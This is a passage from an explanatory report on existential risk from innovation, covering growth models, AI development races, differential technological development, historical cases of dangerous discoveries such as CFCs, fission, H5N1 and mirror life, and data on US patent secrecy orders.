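- **β is greater than α.** Society can then reduce risk by holding consumption at its current level and devoting all further growth to safety. If β is smaller, the only way to become safe is to let consumption shrink towards nothing.
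- **γ is above 1.** Extra consumption has to lose value quickly. At γ = 1 the hazard rate eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow for permanent survival. Below 1 it settles at a level above zero.

γ matters so much because of how the planner chooses x. At the best x, the benefit of 1 per cent more consumption equals the harm from the extra risk it brings. That harm is proportional to the hazard rate times the value of civilization's future. When γ is above 1, the benefit shrinks towards zero as people get richer, while the value of the future approaches a ceiling. The benefit and the harm can then stay equal only if the hazard rate also falls towards zero.

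Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation starts in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and technology in it grows at 2 per cent a year. With the exponents given earlier, the hazard rate peaks about 25 years from now, and the chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65 per cent. This figure is an illustration of the model, not a forecast.

A 65 per cent chance of survival corresponds to a cumulative risk of 0.43, less than a tenth of which comes before the peak. In the long run, the hazard rate in this example falls by only 0.4 per cent a year, so it takes over 170 years to halve, and the dangerous period lasts for centuries. Safety also slows the growth of consumption, which eventually rises by 0.8 per cent a year, although technology would allow 2 per cent. Jumping ten years ahead along the technology path today would raise the chance of survival by about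 0.7 percentage points.

The hazardous share of innovations could stay level or even rise while the hazard rate follows the curve, because the planner doesn't control what people invent. In Jones's model, by contrast, scientists change fields, which could change the share directly.

The philosopher David Thorstad objected that an earlier version of the theory, by Aschenbrenner alone, made risk depend on consumption, whereas the growth of technology plausibly drives the most worrying risks (the forum post *Summary: High risk, low reward* explains this objection). Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 formula includes the level of technology directly, and they believe it withstands the criticism. A remaining objection, from Growiec and Prettner, is that the curve may not appear if something, such as a lack of coordination, prevents people from acting on the danger.

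### Rivalry between states and firms

A reply to Aschenbrenner's online draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), quotes Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, who argues that treating the world as a single planner assumes away almost the whole problem. He says such a planner would spend nothing on nuclear weapons and, after the SARS outbreak, would have invested enough in surveillance and protective equipment to stop COVID-19.

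Shulman's argument has two parts. The first is that safety is a shared benefit. A country with 5 per cent of the world's people gets about 5 per cent of the benefit from making the whole world safer, but it pays the full cost of its own efforts. Politicians' short terms in office further weaken its incentive to act. The second is that states build dangerous weapons because they fear defeat by a rival that has them. This fear can persist at any level of consumption, and greater wealth might even strengthen it, since rich states have more to lose and can afford more weapons.

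Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that slower technological growth could lower cumulative risk if policy failed badly enough and for long enough. International rivalry could well cause such a failure.

Currie (2026) replies more directly in *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, a draft that models competitors who get richer by racing. They stop once they are rich enough, though often later than would be best for everyone. This is a reason to expect wealth to calm commercial races. It doesn't answer Shulman's concern about conquest, because a state that races out of fear can't safely stop alone, however rich it gets.

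*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two AI companies developing a technology while a safety threshold, such as the state of AI alignment research, rises at a fixed rate. Each company earns more the further it is ahead of its rival, but if either gets ahead of the threshold, both risk losing everything. In one equilibrium, the leader races to a chosen distance above the threshold, then waits until safety research or the other company catches up, while the follower always races. In another equilibrium, both companies race forever.

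Firms can sustain the cautious outcome more easily when the hazard is higher, safety research progresses faster, or they are more patient. Races may therefore last longest where the danger seems small. Faster safety research doesn't guarantee restraint, since perpetual racing can still be an equilibrium even when safety advances at nearly the technology's maximum speed.

Whether competitors can observe one another also matters. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), when disaster risk is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If firms can't observe one another well, they enter a war of attrition, each waiting for the others to give up. The number of competitors may matter too. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues shows that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms,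 more of it goes towards speed.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing against an opponent. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A laboratory game leaves out the laws, reputations and politics that constrain real companies, but the result suggests that people who are equally willing to take risks may choose different research depending on their position in a race.

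### Developing protection first

If rivals won't give up a dangerous technology, it may still be possible to have protection ready before it arrives. This is the idea behind differential technological development, Bostrom's principle of speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it. Sandberg finds a very early example in ancient China's school of Mo Zi, whose members spread knowledge of defensive warfare in the hope of making attacks impractical.

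Some protective technologies make a dangerous technology itself safer, like the electronic locks that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s. Others limit the damage without changing the technology, as seat belts do. Still others replace it, as solar power can by providing electricity without the emissions from coal.

The case for the principle begins with the weakness of bans. Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture" is that if research continues, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology makes possible. If so, bans mostly delay discoveries, and Sandberg finds that none of the bans he reviewed was completely effective. But the order of discovery can still change. Sandberg suggests that vaccines could have come before long sea voyages, in which case the Americas might have escaped their worst epidemics.

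Another advantage is that a protective project may need only one supporter. If 20 funders each have an independent 10 per cent chance of recognizing its value, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one will pay for it. The same arithmetic applies to dangerous projects. If each funder has a 10 per cent chance of mistakenly backing one, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one will, even if the others all refuse. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

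Modest changes in priorities may not be enough when there are many dangers. In the earlier example of ten black balls with one antidote each, people had a 1 in 1,024 chance of drawing every antidote in time. If antidotes arrive at twice the average rate of black balls, the chance rises to only 1.7 per cent, and at nine times the rate it is 35 per cent. Technologies that protect against a whole class of dangers are therefore especially valuable. Sandberg's examples include vaccines that work against a whole family of pathogens.

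The history of energy shows how research can get stuck on a harmful path and how policy can redirect it. Clancy describes a model by Acemoglu and colleagues in which fossil fuels start out more efficient than renewable energy. Everyone uses fossil fuels, so improving them is profitable and their advantage grows. In the model, a carbon tax combined with research subsidies can reverse this process until renewable energy needs no more help, but the reversal becomes more expensive the longer governments wait. Solar panels have followed a similar course, with their price falling by about 20 per cent each time the total quantity shipped doubled.

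### Knowing which research is dangerous

Differential development works only if people can tell which technologies will protect and which will harm, and experts have made serious mistakes about this. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, predicted that it would make war impossible. Soviet censors saw no military value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's 1960s work on surfaces that did not reflect radar, so they let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to develop the stealth bomber.

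Sandberg thinks such judgments are easier when the danger comes from a defining feature of the technology. Nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones that people could predict the power of nuclear weapons long before anyone built one. Gradual progress and slow adoption also help, because people can learn from weaker versions. General-purpose technologies are the hardest to judge, since their effects are mostly indirect.

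Even good reviewers would raise many false alarms. If 100 of 100,000 projects were hazardous, reviewers who caught 90 per cent of those and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the rest would flag about 5,100 projects, of which only 90 would be hazardous. Stopping every flagged project would cut the hazardous share by nearly nine-tenths, but it would also end about 5,000 harmless projects. Directing extra money to protective work avoids ending harmless projects, although a mistaken choice could speed up something dangerous.

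Protective technologies also help only if people use them. The US military was slow to adopt locks on nuclear weapons because many officers resented them, and some of the codes may have been set to all zeros. Sandberg expects differential development to meet resistance wherever people see themselves as competing for a fixed prize, which is how many states view military power.

### How AI changes these forces

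The need for collaborators is a barrier to harmful research, and AI could weaken it. In New Things Under the Sun, Clancy imagines a moderately wealthy but disturbed person working with a language model to develop a biological weapon. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) describes new possibilities that AI may open in the nuclear field, including small groups building weapons with limited resources.

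Research teams that use AI seem to be slightly smaller. *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?* (2026) measured signs of AI-assisted writing in scientific papers. Going from the lowest possible score to the highest was associated with a 21.3 per cent smaller expected team. In a matched sample of papers from PLoS journals, those with more AI assistance had 5.81 authors on average, against 6.07 for the others. These are associations, and small teams may simply need more help with writing. The scores are also weak evidence of AI's part in the research itself, which can be much larger. For example, Gan, the sole author of a mathematical model of AI development, used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft.

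A reduction of a fifth would do little to help a secret project. In the earlier example, where each member has a 5 per cent chance of exposing the plan, shrinking a team from 20 people to 16 raises its chance of staying hidden from 36 to 44 per cent. Replacing all but two members with AI raises it to 90 per cent. Commercial AI services can restore part of the barrier by refusing dangerous requests and watching for suspicious use, but people who run a model on their own computers can avoid that monitoring.

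AI could change the share of discoveries that are dangerous if it speeds up some kinds of research more than others. In the discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, one commenter cites Wei Dai's argument that safe advanced AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and receives less effort. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many researchers. If either argument is right, adding researchers or computing power across the board would favour the dangerous work. Protection against disease is at a similar disadvantage where it depends on clinical trials and manufacturing, which faster research alone doesn't shorten much.

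AI also speeds up defence, but defensive and offensive skills overlap. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) gives the example of AI that tests computer systems for weaknesses, which can help defenders repair flaws or attackers exploit them. In response, *Asymmetry by Design* proposes differential access, in which developers give defenders certain capabilities first. This version of differential development changes who has a tool instead of which tool exists.

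An early start helps only defenders who use it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that defenders have to find every flaw, because an attacker can exploit any they miss. Some companies have begun investing in AI defences, but organizations that don't will become easier targets as attackers improve. The same new AI tool could therefore make well-run companies safer and poorly protected ones less safe.

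The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. The report also warns that developing AI for defence may speed up offensive capabilities in unpredictable ways. This risk makes it harder to decide which research to favour, because a project's protective value depends on what else people learn from it.

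Gan models an extreme form of putting protection first in AI development, in which a company devotes all its computing power to safety research for a time and then follows the development path it would have taken anyway. The delay is less of a setback than one might expect because computing power quadruples every year in the scenario. A company that starts a year late can repeat the original research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and can use the rest for safety.

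The time a company has depends on its rivals. Gan allows 12 months of delay beyond the 18 months that development would take at full speed, because the AI Futures Project estimates that a competitor would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. To keep the monthly risk below a ceiling of around 1 per cent, safety research has to reduce the danger from the final model 57-fold, which is nearly six halvings. At the assumed productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months of the company's entire computing power, so the full reduction takes about 17 months. If safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed, no plan could both stay below the ceiling and meet the 30-month deadline.

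When safety research is just productive enough for this strategy to deliver both promised results, one version of it leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent at full speed in the scenario's central case. Under that version, customers also lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. Nobody has yet measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

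## Historical cases of dangerous discoveries

People often cite seven discoveries since the 1920s as examples of dangerous innovation. They include a household refrigerant, an altered flu virus and, most recently, mirror life, which people fear but nobody has yet created. In some cases people saw the danger before they made the discovery, but in one case they took almost 50 years to notice it.

### Chlorofluorocarbons (1928)

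Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, and leaks sometimes killed people. In 1928 the chemist Thomas Midgley and his colleagues, working for General Motors, identified chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a replacement because they don't burn and are barely toxic. Midgley later demonstrated both properties by inhaling the gas and blowing out a candle with it.

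The stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also made them dangerous. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light frees chlorine that destroys ozone. Midgley could hardly have tested for this in 1928, because the first theory of how the ozone layer forms dates from 1930. James Lovelock detected CFCs in ordinary air in the early 1970s with a very sensitive instrument he had invented. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would reach the stratosphere and destroy ozone there. The recognition lag, meaning the time between a discovery and the general recognition that it is dangerous, was about 46 years, or 57 if we count to 1985, when British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica.

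Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could damage the ozone layer without anyone intending harm. Each person who used an aerosol can or scrapped an old refrigerator released a little of these gases, and the thinner ozone layer let through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. But a fairly small number of companies made CFCs, and they could also make substitutes. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production and later to end it, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

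### Nuclear fission (1938)

Physicists foresaw the danger of nuclear energy before they discovered fission. Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 without knowing which element could sustain one. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were astonished to find in December 1938 that uranium nuclei could split, but when Szilard heard of the result, he saw at once that uranium might sustain a chain reaction.

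Leo Szilard asked other physicists to keep their fission results secret. Bostrom writes that Szilard could either withhold his reasons and persuade few people, or explain them and spread the idea further. Despite his request, a group in Paris published its measurements in 1939.

Szilard then changed course and, with Albert Einstein, wrote to President Roosevelt. After some committee work and encouragement from Britain, the US government set out to build the bomb as fast as it could. Early recognition of the danger therefore sped up the weapon's development. Many of the scientists had joined because they feared that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first, but they kept working after Germany's defeat. The attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 killed more than 100,000 people.

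The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later. Spies helped, though an estimate Bostrom cites suggests that Soviet scientists would have succeeded within another year or two without them. At the peak of the Cold War there were 70,000 nuclear warheads. Nobody has used one in war since 1945, and as far as anyone knows, only states have ever had them. The main obstacle for other groups is still the scarcity of fissile material, which the bombs in Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment don't require. Szilard could not have known in 1933 that this obstacle would exist, and no policy created it.

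### Recombinant DNA (1972)

In 1971 biologists became worried about an experiment planned by Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, which would put genes from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. They asked whether escaped bacteria could spread cancer, and Berg put the experiment off. In 1972 his laboratory made the first molecule that joined DNA from different species. Two years later he and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to pause the experiments that most worried the group.

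About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could continue, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US government issued guidelines in 1976 and loosened them within a few years as evidence of safety accumulated. Laboratories worldwide adopted the technique without causing the epidemics that people had feared, and by 1982 it was being used to make human insulin for diabetics.

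The early rules may have prevented an accident, but they can't explain why no epidemic followed even after the rules loosened and the work expanded many times over. The experiments were probably much safer than biologists had feared. Still, it would be odd to call recombinant DNA harmless, because it made other dangerous discoveries possible, including the mousepox and flu experiments of later decades, which both relied on genetic engineering. Whether it counts as a hazardous innovation depends on whether we judge it by the fears of 1974 or by what people have since done with it.

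### The mousepox experiment (2001)

An Australian team looking for a way to control mouse plagues tested an altered mousepox virus that was meant to make mice infertile. The virus killed them instead, even those that had been vaccinated. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) describes the alarm that followed when the team published this result in 2001.

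Mousepox doesn't infect people, but the worry was that a similar change might make a related virus, such as smallpox, deadly to vaccinated people. The danger was a complete surprise, but the researchers understood the implications before they published, so the recognition lag was close to zero. Repeating the work would have required a specialist virus laboratory, and there were many around the world.

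Another paper soon compared the smallpox virus with the virus in the smallpox vaccine. Some scientists valued both papers for their insights into infectious disease, while others thought terrorists could use them as a guide. Nobody is known to have used either for harm. In October 2001 somebody mailed anthrax to members of Congress and the media. In 2017 the National Academies counted this attack as the only serious biosecurity incident to have occurred in the United States. Anthrax had long been known, so the attack didn't depend on any of the new research.

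Journal editors agreed afterwards that some results were too dangerous to print, but they couldn't define which ones. In 2005 the US government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. Almost all life science could count as dual use, so the board defined a much smaller category, "dual use research of concern", for work that others could directly misapply to threaten health, crops or the environment.

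### Bird flu that spreads between mammals (2011–2012)

Unlike the mousepox team, which discovered a danger by accident, two groups of flu researchers looked for one deliberately. In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team had made a version of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread easily between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin presented similar work soon afterwards. According to *Dangerous Science* (Rozell, 2020), the US National Institutes of Health paid for both studies to find out how easily the virus could become a more serious threat naturally.

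Most people infected with H5N1 had caught it directly from birds. Estimates of the share of infected people it kills range from 1 to 60 per cent, compared with about 0.1 per cent in the pandemics of 1957 and 1968, which each killed more than a million people. But those estimates are for the natural virus, and an altered one may be more or less deadly. In Fouchier's published results, none of the ferrets that caught the altered virus through the air died.

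In November 2011 the US advisory board recommended leaving the methods out of both papers, the first time it had given such advice. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence under a law meant to stop the spread of weapons. In January 2012 leading flu laboratories agreed to pause their work. A World Health Organization panel then favoured full publication, and in March the US board reversed its position. Critics attributed the reversal to pressure from other scientists. Both papers appeared later that year.

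No known harm has followed. Two expert panels reviewed the same results within months of each other and reached opposite conclusions, which shows how hard it is to agree on what counts as a hazardous discovery.

The United States Government's (2026) policy of 20 July 2026 ends federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of making a biological agent more harmful or more transmissible, or of defeating immunity to it, if the consequences for society could be serious. The virologist Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, reads it as a ban on experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objects that the policy defines several kinds of research so broadly that stopping them would weaken the country's response to infectious disease. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance, and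 an earlier suspension of funding stays in force until they do.

A rule about which projects to fund can't prevent a surprise like the mousepox result, so the policy also requires researchers to stop immediately if their work turns out to be dangerous in a way they hadn't expected, and to report it within 24 hours.

### A drug-discovery model that could propose poisons (2022)

In 2022 scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that used machine learning to search for new medicines, published a warning about their own software. A Swiss government laboratory that works on chemical and biological threats had invited them to speak about possible misuse, which they said they had never considered. They then tested whether their model could propose toxic molecules. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 candidates, including known nerve agents and new molecules that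 it predicted would be even more toxic.

The company made none of these molecules, so their toxicity is only a prediction. Anyone who wanted to use one would still need the materials and skill to make it. Existing nerve agents are already deadly enough to limit how much danger a new one adds. The ease of the search was more worrying, because a handful of people with a computer and largely public data had done in an afternoon what would once have required a research programme at a weapons laboratory.

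The scientists withheld the details, and no known harm has followed. The new US policy wouldn't apply to work like this because it covers biological agents. Even in biology, it mostly doesn't regulate purely computational design, although the White House will convene a group to monitor work that combines biology and AI.

### Mirror life (2024–2026)

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life almost always uses only one of them. Chemists can already make some large mirror-image proteins, which interest drug developers because the body is slow to break them down. With much more progress, scientists might be able to build a whole bacterium from mirror-image molecules. In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that nobody should build one unless strong evidence emerges that it would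 be safe.

Immune systems recognize bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might get past the defences of people, animals and plants. The viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of all plant and animal species. They thought the likely benefits were small, since there are other ways to make useful mirror molecules.

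*Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that scientists had already raised the same concern in the journal *Science* in 1992. Yet in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a project that aimed to build mirror cells, and Chinese and European funders supported related work. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) notes that scientists had discussed the risks informally for decades, but nobody had assessed them thoroughly until mirror life began to look feasible. One could therefore date recognition of this danger to either 1992 or 2024.

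Part of the push to assess mirror life came from people whose job was to look for such risks. Ornes, in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, reports that someone in the biosecurity group at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, suggested looking into it. In 2019 Open Philanthropy began funding biosecurity research by Kevin Esvelt at MIT that covered the subject. Some of the scientists who later studied the danger had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. They spent weeks searching the literature for evidence against the danger, according to The New York Times (2024). Most of the 38 people who wrote the eventual warning had started out as sceptics.

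Adamala and colleagues estimated that the ability to create mirror life was at least a decade away and would require large investments, and Ireland gives a range of 10 to 30 years. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's March 2026 brief, *Mirror Life*, warned that continued progress could lower the cost and so increase the number of people able to try. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* concludes that keeping the work secret isn't feasible, because the materials and expertise are already spread around the world.

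By early 2026, the researchers who had warned about mirror bacteria believed that nobody was still trying to make them. Several American funders had ruled out paying for such work, and UNESCO's bioethics committee had recommended a worldwide moratorium, though none was in place. The US policy of July 2026 bars federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. Scientists still disagree about the intermediate steps. A mirror ribosome, for example, could make mirror proteins easier to manufacture but would also bring a mirror cell closer.

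The scientific case also has a gap. Computer simulations suggest that few antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but nobody has yet shown that immune systems would fail to detect them. Some of the sugars that help immune systems recognize foreign cells vary in handedness between species, so recognition might depend less on one form than assumed in the warning. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, thinks laboratory tests could answer the question without making mirror life easier to create. If the tests showed that immune systems cope well, the warning might prove to be a false alarm.

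### Warnings that turned out to be wrong

As with recombinant DNA, the danger feared from a new strain of the bacterium that causes botulism did not appear. Researchers at California's health department announced in 2013 that they had found the strain. Botulinum toxins are among the most dangerous to humans, and this one had no known antidote, so the researchers withheld the strain's genetic information. Later work showed that existing antitoxins could block the toxin. The fear was reasonable given the evidence in 2013, but withholding the data may have slowed the research that dispelled it.

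Two cases can't show how often such fears are wrong. For *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts for examples of governments regulating a risk that wasn't real. They found 88 alleged cases.

Only four of the 88 cases were false alarms by the standard Hansen and Tickner set in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. Regulators had to have acted against the suspected risk, and later evidence had to show with at least 67 per cent confidence that the risk did not exist. About a third of the cases were real risks. Critics had dismissed acid rain, for example, but a US government assessment in 1996 found that it had damaged sensitive mountain forests. In another third, the evidence was still uncertain or disputed. Most of the rest were alarms that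 had never led to regulation, risks that critics had defined too narrowly, or measures that reduced one risk while creating another.

The most expensive of the four was probably the American swine flu programme of 1976. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain that resembled the 1918 flu, and one of them died. President Ford committed $135 million to vaccinating the whole country. One member of the expert committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until signs of a pandemic were clearer, but the government went ahead at once. About 40 million of 200 million Americans had received the vaccine when it became clear no epidemic was coming, and the programme caused some deaths.

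The other three were a warning label on saccharin, US regulators' reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn against a blight that did not return. Saccharin and food irradiation are human innovations, but flu and corn blight are natural diseases, so those two cases provide no direct evidence about how often people wrongly fear a new technology.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with real dangers that people ignored, but their figure of 4 in 88 may well be too low. If every case in the uncertain third turned out to be harmless, and regulators had acted in all of them, the total would rise to about 33. The definition also leaves out the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, because no government restricted the vaccine, though the claim frightened many parents.

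The 88 cases can't be used to estimate the chance that a warning is false, even if they were all sorted correctly, because critics had already picked them out as likely mistakes. Estimating that chance would require recording warnings as people make them and following each one for decades.

### What changed between the cases

The table includes the seven main cases and the botulism strain. For recombinant DNA and the botulism strain, the third column gives the date of the fear.

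| Case | Made or found | Danger recognized | How the danger arose | What causing harm would take | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 1928 | 1974 | Surprise | Ordinary use by millions of people | Ozone loss and skin cancer |
| Nuclear fission | 1938 | 1933 | Foreseen, then sought | A large state programme | More than 100,000 deaths in 1945 |
| Recombinant DNA | 1972 | 1971 | Foreseen, but did not appear | A biology laboratory | None of the kind feared |
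| Mousepox | 2001 | 2001 | Surprise | A specialist laboratory | None known |
| H5N1 studies | 2011 | Before the work began | Sought, in order to study it | A specialist laboratory | None known |
| Botulism strain | 2013 | 2013 | Suspected, but did not appear | A specialist laboratory | None known |
| Drug-discovery model | 2022 | 2022 | Sought, as a demonstration | A computer, then a chemistry laboratory | None known |
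| Mirror life | Not yet made | 1992 or 2024 | Foreseen | Large investments and major advances | None |

Much of the apparent fall in the resources needed for dangerous discoveries comes from comparing nuclear physics with biology. The atomic bomb took a national effort, while specialist laboratories did the mousepox and flu work, and a small company could use a computer to list poisons. Within biology, small expert teams could already do the feared work in the 1970s, and the flu experiments of 2011 probably needed more elaborate laboratories than Berg's did. Mirror life is an exception to the trend because it would be harder to create than anything biologists have yet engineered. CFCs are another, since a customer with a spray can could contribute to the harm.

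The dangers in the later cases came to light much sooner than the danger of CFCs, perhaps because scientists have become more alert. There is some evidence for this. Universities, journals and governments now have people who look for misuse, and such people prompted both the drug-model test and the study of mirror life. But physicists also saw the danger of nuclear energy early, long before these arrangements existed. How soon a danger is noticed may depend more on the type of harm than on the date. It is easy to see that a deadlier virus is dangerous, but much harder to foresee that a seemingly harmless gas will destroy ozone 20 kilometres up.

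Another, simpler reason for the short lags is that recent cases with long lags can't be on the list yet. If a chemical that went on sale in 2010 has a hidden danger that will take 46 years to come to light, nobody will know until 2056. Correcting for late recognition requires data on how long recognition usually takes.

It isn't clear that dangerous discoveries now come more often from work meant to protect people, because the comparison depends on how we classify fission. Of the five cases since 2001, the flu studies, the botulism research and the drug-model test had a protective purpose. Of the three earlier cases, only CFCs clearly did, as a safer replacement for poisonous refrigerants. But many of the Manhattan Project's scientists thought they were protecting the world from a German bomb. If we count fission as protective for that reason, the earlier share goes from one in three to two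 in three, slightly above the three in five since 2001.

All the large harms in the table came from the two oldest discoveries. Precautions may have prevented harm from the others, or the dangers may have been smaller than people feared. The later discoveries have also had less time to do damage. Even CFCs had no known harms seventeen years after their invention.

### Why the cases cannot give a share

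A list of famous dangerous discoveries can't show what fraction of all discoveries are dangerous, because people chose the cases for being dangerous. The list includes only some of the dangerous discoveries and omits nearly everything else that scientists and inventors did in the past century. For example, it includes CFCs, which Midgley's team found in 1928, but not penicillin, which Alexander Fleming discovered the same year.

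For the same reason, the list can't show a trend. Two of the seven main cases come from the half-century before 1972 and five from the half-century or so since, which is two and a half times as many. The table shows what this would mean for the hazardous share if the list were complete.

| Growth in the total number of innovations between the two periods | What happened to the hazardous share |
|---|---|
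| None | Rose to 2.5 times its earlier level |
| 2.5 times as many | Stayed level |
| 10 times as many | Fell to a quarter |

The same seven cases fit all three rows. Choosing between them requires a count of all innovations in both periods.

The officials who planned the swine flu programme had a similar problem. They acted partly because they believed that no new flu strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. But until laboratories could tell strains apart, a new one that infected a few hundred people and then died out would have gone unnoticed. The known strains were mostly those that had caused epidemics, so the rule seemed to have no exceptions. At Fort Dix, doctors happened to detect a strain that died out without causing an epidemic.

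Lists also reflect their compilers' interests. The European Environment Agency's *EEA draws key lessons from history on using precaution in policy-making* (2002) announced a collection of cases ranging from CFCs to mad cow disease. According to Hansen and Tickner, every case study concerned a danger that people had ignored despite early warnings. The editors had asked industry for examples of unnecessary precaution but received none they considered suitable. Someone who read only that collection would conclude that the authorities respond too late, while the cases of recombinant DNA, mousepox and bird flu alone would suggest that scientists raise the alarm immediately, and sometimes too early.

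The count of dangerous discoveries is incomplete too. States don't publish their secret weapons research, and some published experiments may be dangerous in ways nobody has noticed. The US advisory board reviewed only six worrying manuscripts between 2005 and 2012. The National Academies point out that some people think the small number means there is little to worry about, while others think it means the system misses most of the dangerous work. Nobody can tell which is right, because journals don't pool their data on papers they reject or change for security reasons.

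Which discoveries count as dangerous also depends on the threshold. Fission, the altered flu virus and mirror life might qualify if the threshold were the ability to kill more than a billion people, but the other four probably would not.

A single case can disprove a general claim. The history of fission, for example, disproves the claim that recognizing a danger early always stops people from building the weapon. But to estimate what share of innovations are dangerous, researchers need a set chosen without knowing which ones were dangerous, such as all the medicines approved in a given year.

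## Measured shares in patents, biology, medicines and chemicals

A few institutions check every item in a large set and flag the ones that concern them. The US patent office screens patent applications, some journals screen manuscripts, and regulators track new medicines and chemicals. Dividing the number of flagged items by the total gives a share, which can't be calculated from a list of famous cases. But each institution uses its own criteria, and most are not looking for discoveries that could kill a billion people.

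### Patents under secrecy orders

Staff at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) compare each patent application with a list of sensitive subjects and send any match to a defence agency or another interested government agency. If the head of that agency thinks publication would harm national security, the patent commissioner must issue a secrecy order (USPTO, 2025). The order blocks the patent and forbids the inventor to reveal the invention. It lasts a year, but the agency can renew it every year.

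The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group that follows government secrecy, obtains the yearly counts from the patent office. FAS's *Invention Secrecy Activity* covers fiscal years 2020 to 2024, which end on 30 September. Earlier counts come from notices such as FAS (2009, 2013, 2015) and from Aftergood's *Patent Office Reports on Invention Secrecy* (2006) and *Invention Secrecy Orders Reach a 20 Year High* (2014).

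The table divides new orders by two totals. USPTO's *FY 2025 Agency Financial Report* lists the patents issued each year up to 2021, and StatNano's *Published patent applications in USPTO (Patent)* lists the applications published each year from 2015.

| Fiscal year | New secrecy orders | Per 100,000 patents issued | Per 100,000 applications published | Order count from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 108 | 66 | – | Aftergood |
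| 2009 | 103 | 62 | – | FAS |
| 2010 | About 86 | 41 | – | FAS |
| 2011 | 143 | 65 | – | FAS |
| 2013 | 139 | 52 | – | FAS |
| 2014 | 97 | 32 | – | Aftergood |
| 2015 | 95 | 32 | 25 | FAS |
| 2016 | 121 | 40 | 32 | FAS |
| 2017 | 132 | 42 | 35 | FAS |
| 2018 | 85 | 28 | 23 | FAS |
| 2020 | 45 | 12 | 11 | FAS |
| 2021 | 61 | 18 | 15 | FAS |
| 2022 | 87 | – | 21 | FAS |
| 2023 | 125 | – | 30 | FAS |
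| 2024 | 356 | – | 83 | FAS |

Between 2006 and 2020, new orders fell from 66 to 12 per 100,000 patents issued. The rate fell partly because the office issued more than twice as many patents in 2020 as in 2006, and it can raise that number just by examining old applications faster. But the number of new orders also fell by more than half.

The climb after 2020 started from an unusually low point. The number of orders in effect rose by 86 during fiscal 2019, so agencies must have imposed at least 86 new ones that year, almost twice as many as in 2020. By 2023 the share of published applications had only returned to roughly its 2016 level. Only 2024 stands out, with a share more than double the previous high in that column.

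The choice of denominator affects the level of the share more than its trend. USPTO counted 594,143 utility applications in fiscal 2023, compared with 418,249 published, probably because its count includes requests to continue examining existing applications. USPTO's *Patent Stats* (2025) separates those requests from "serialized" filings, which are new cases. USPTO (2026) reports about 475,233 serialized filings in fiscal 2025, 2 per cent more than the year before. That implies about 466,000 in 2024, or 76 secrecy orders per 100,000 serialized filings, compared with 83 per 100,000 published applications. The choice of total cannot explain the 2024 jump, since published applications grew by 3 per cent that year while secrecy orders nearly tripled.

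### What happened in 2024

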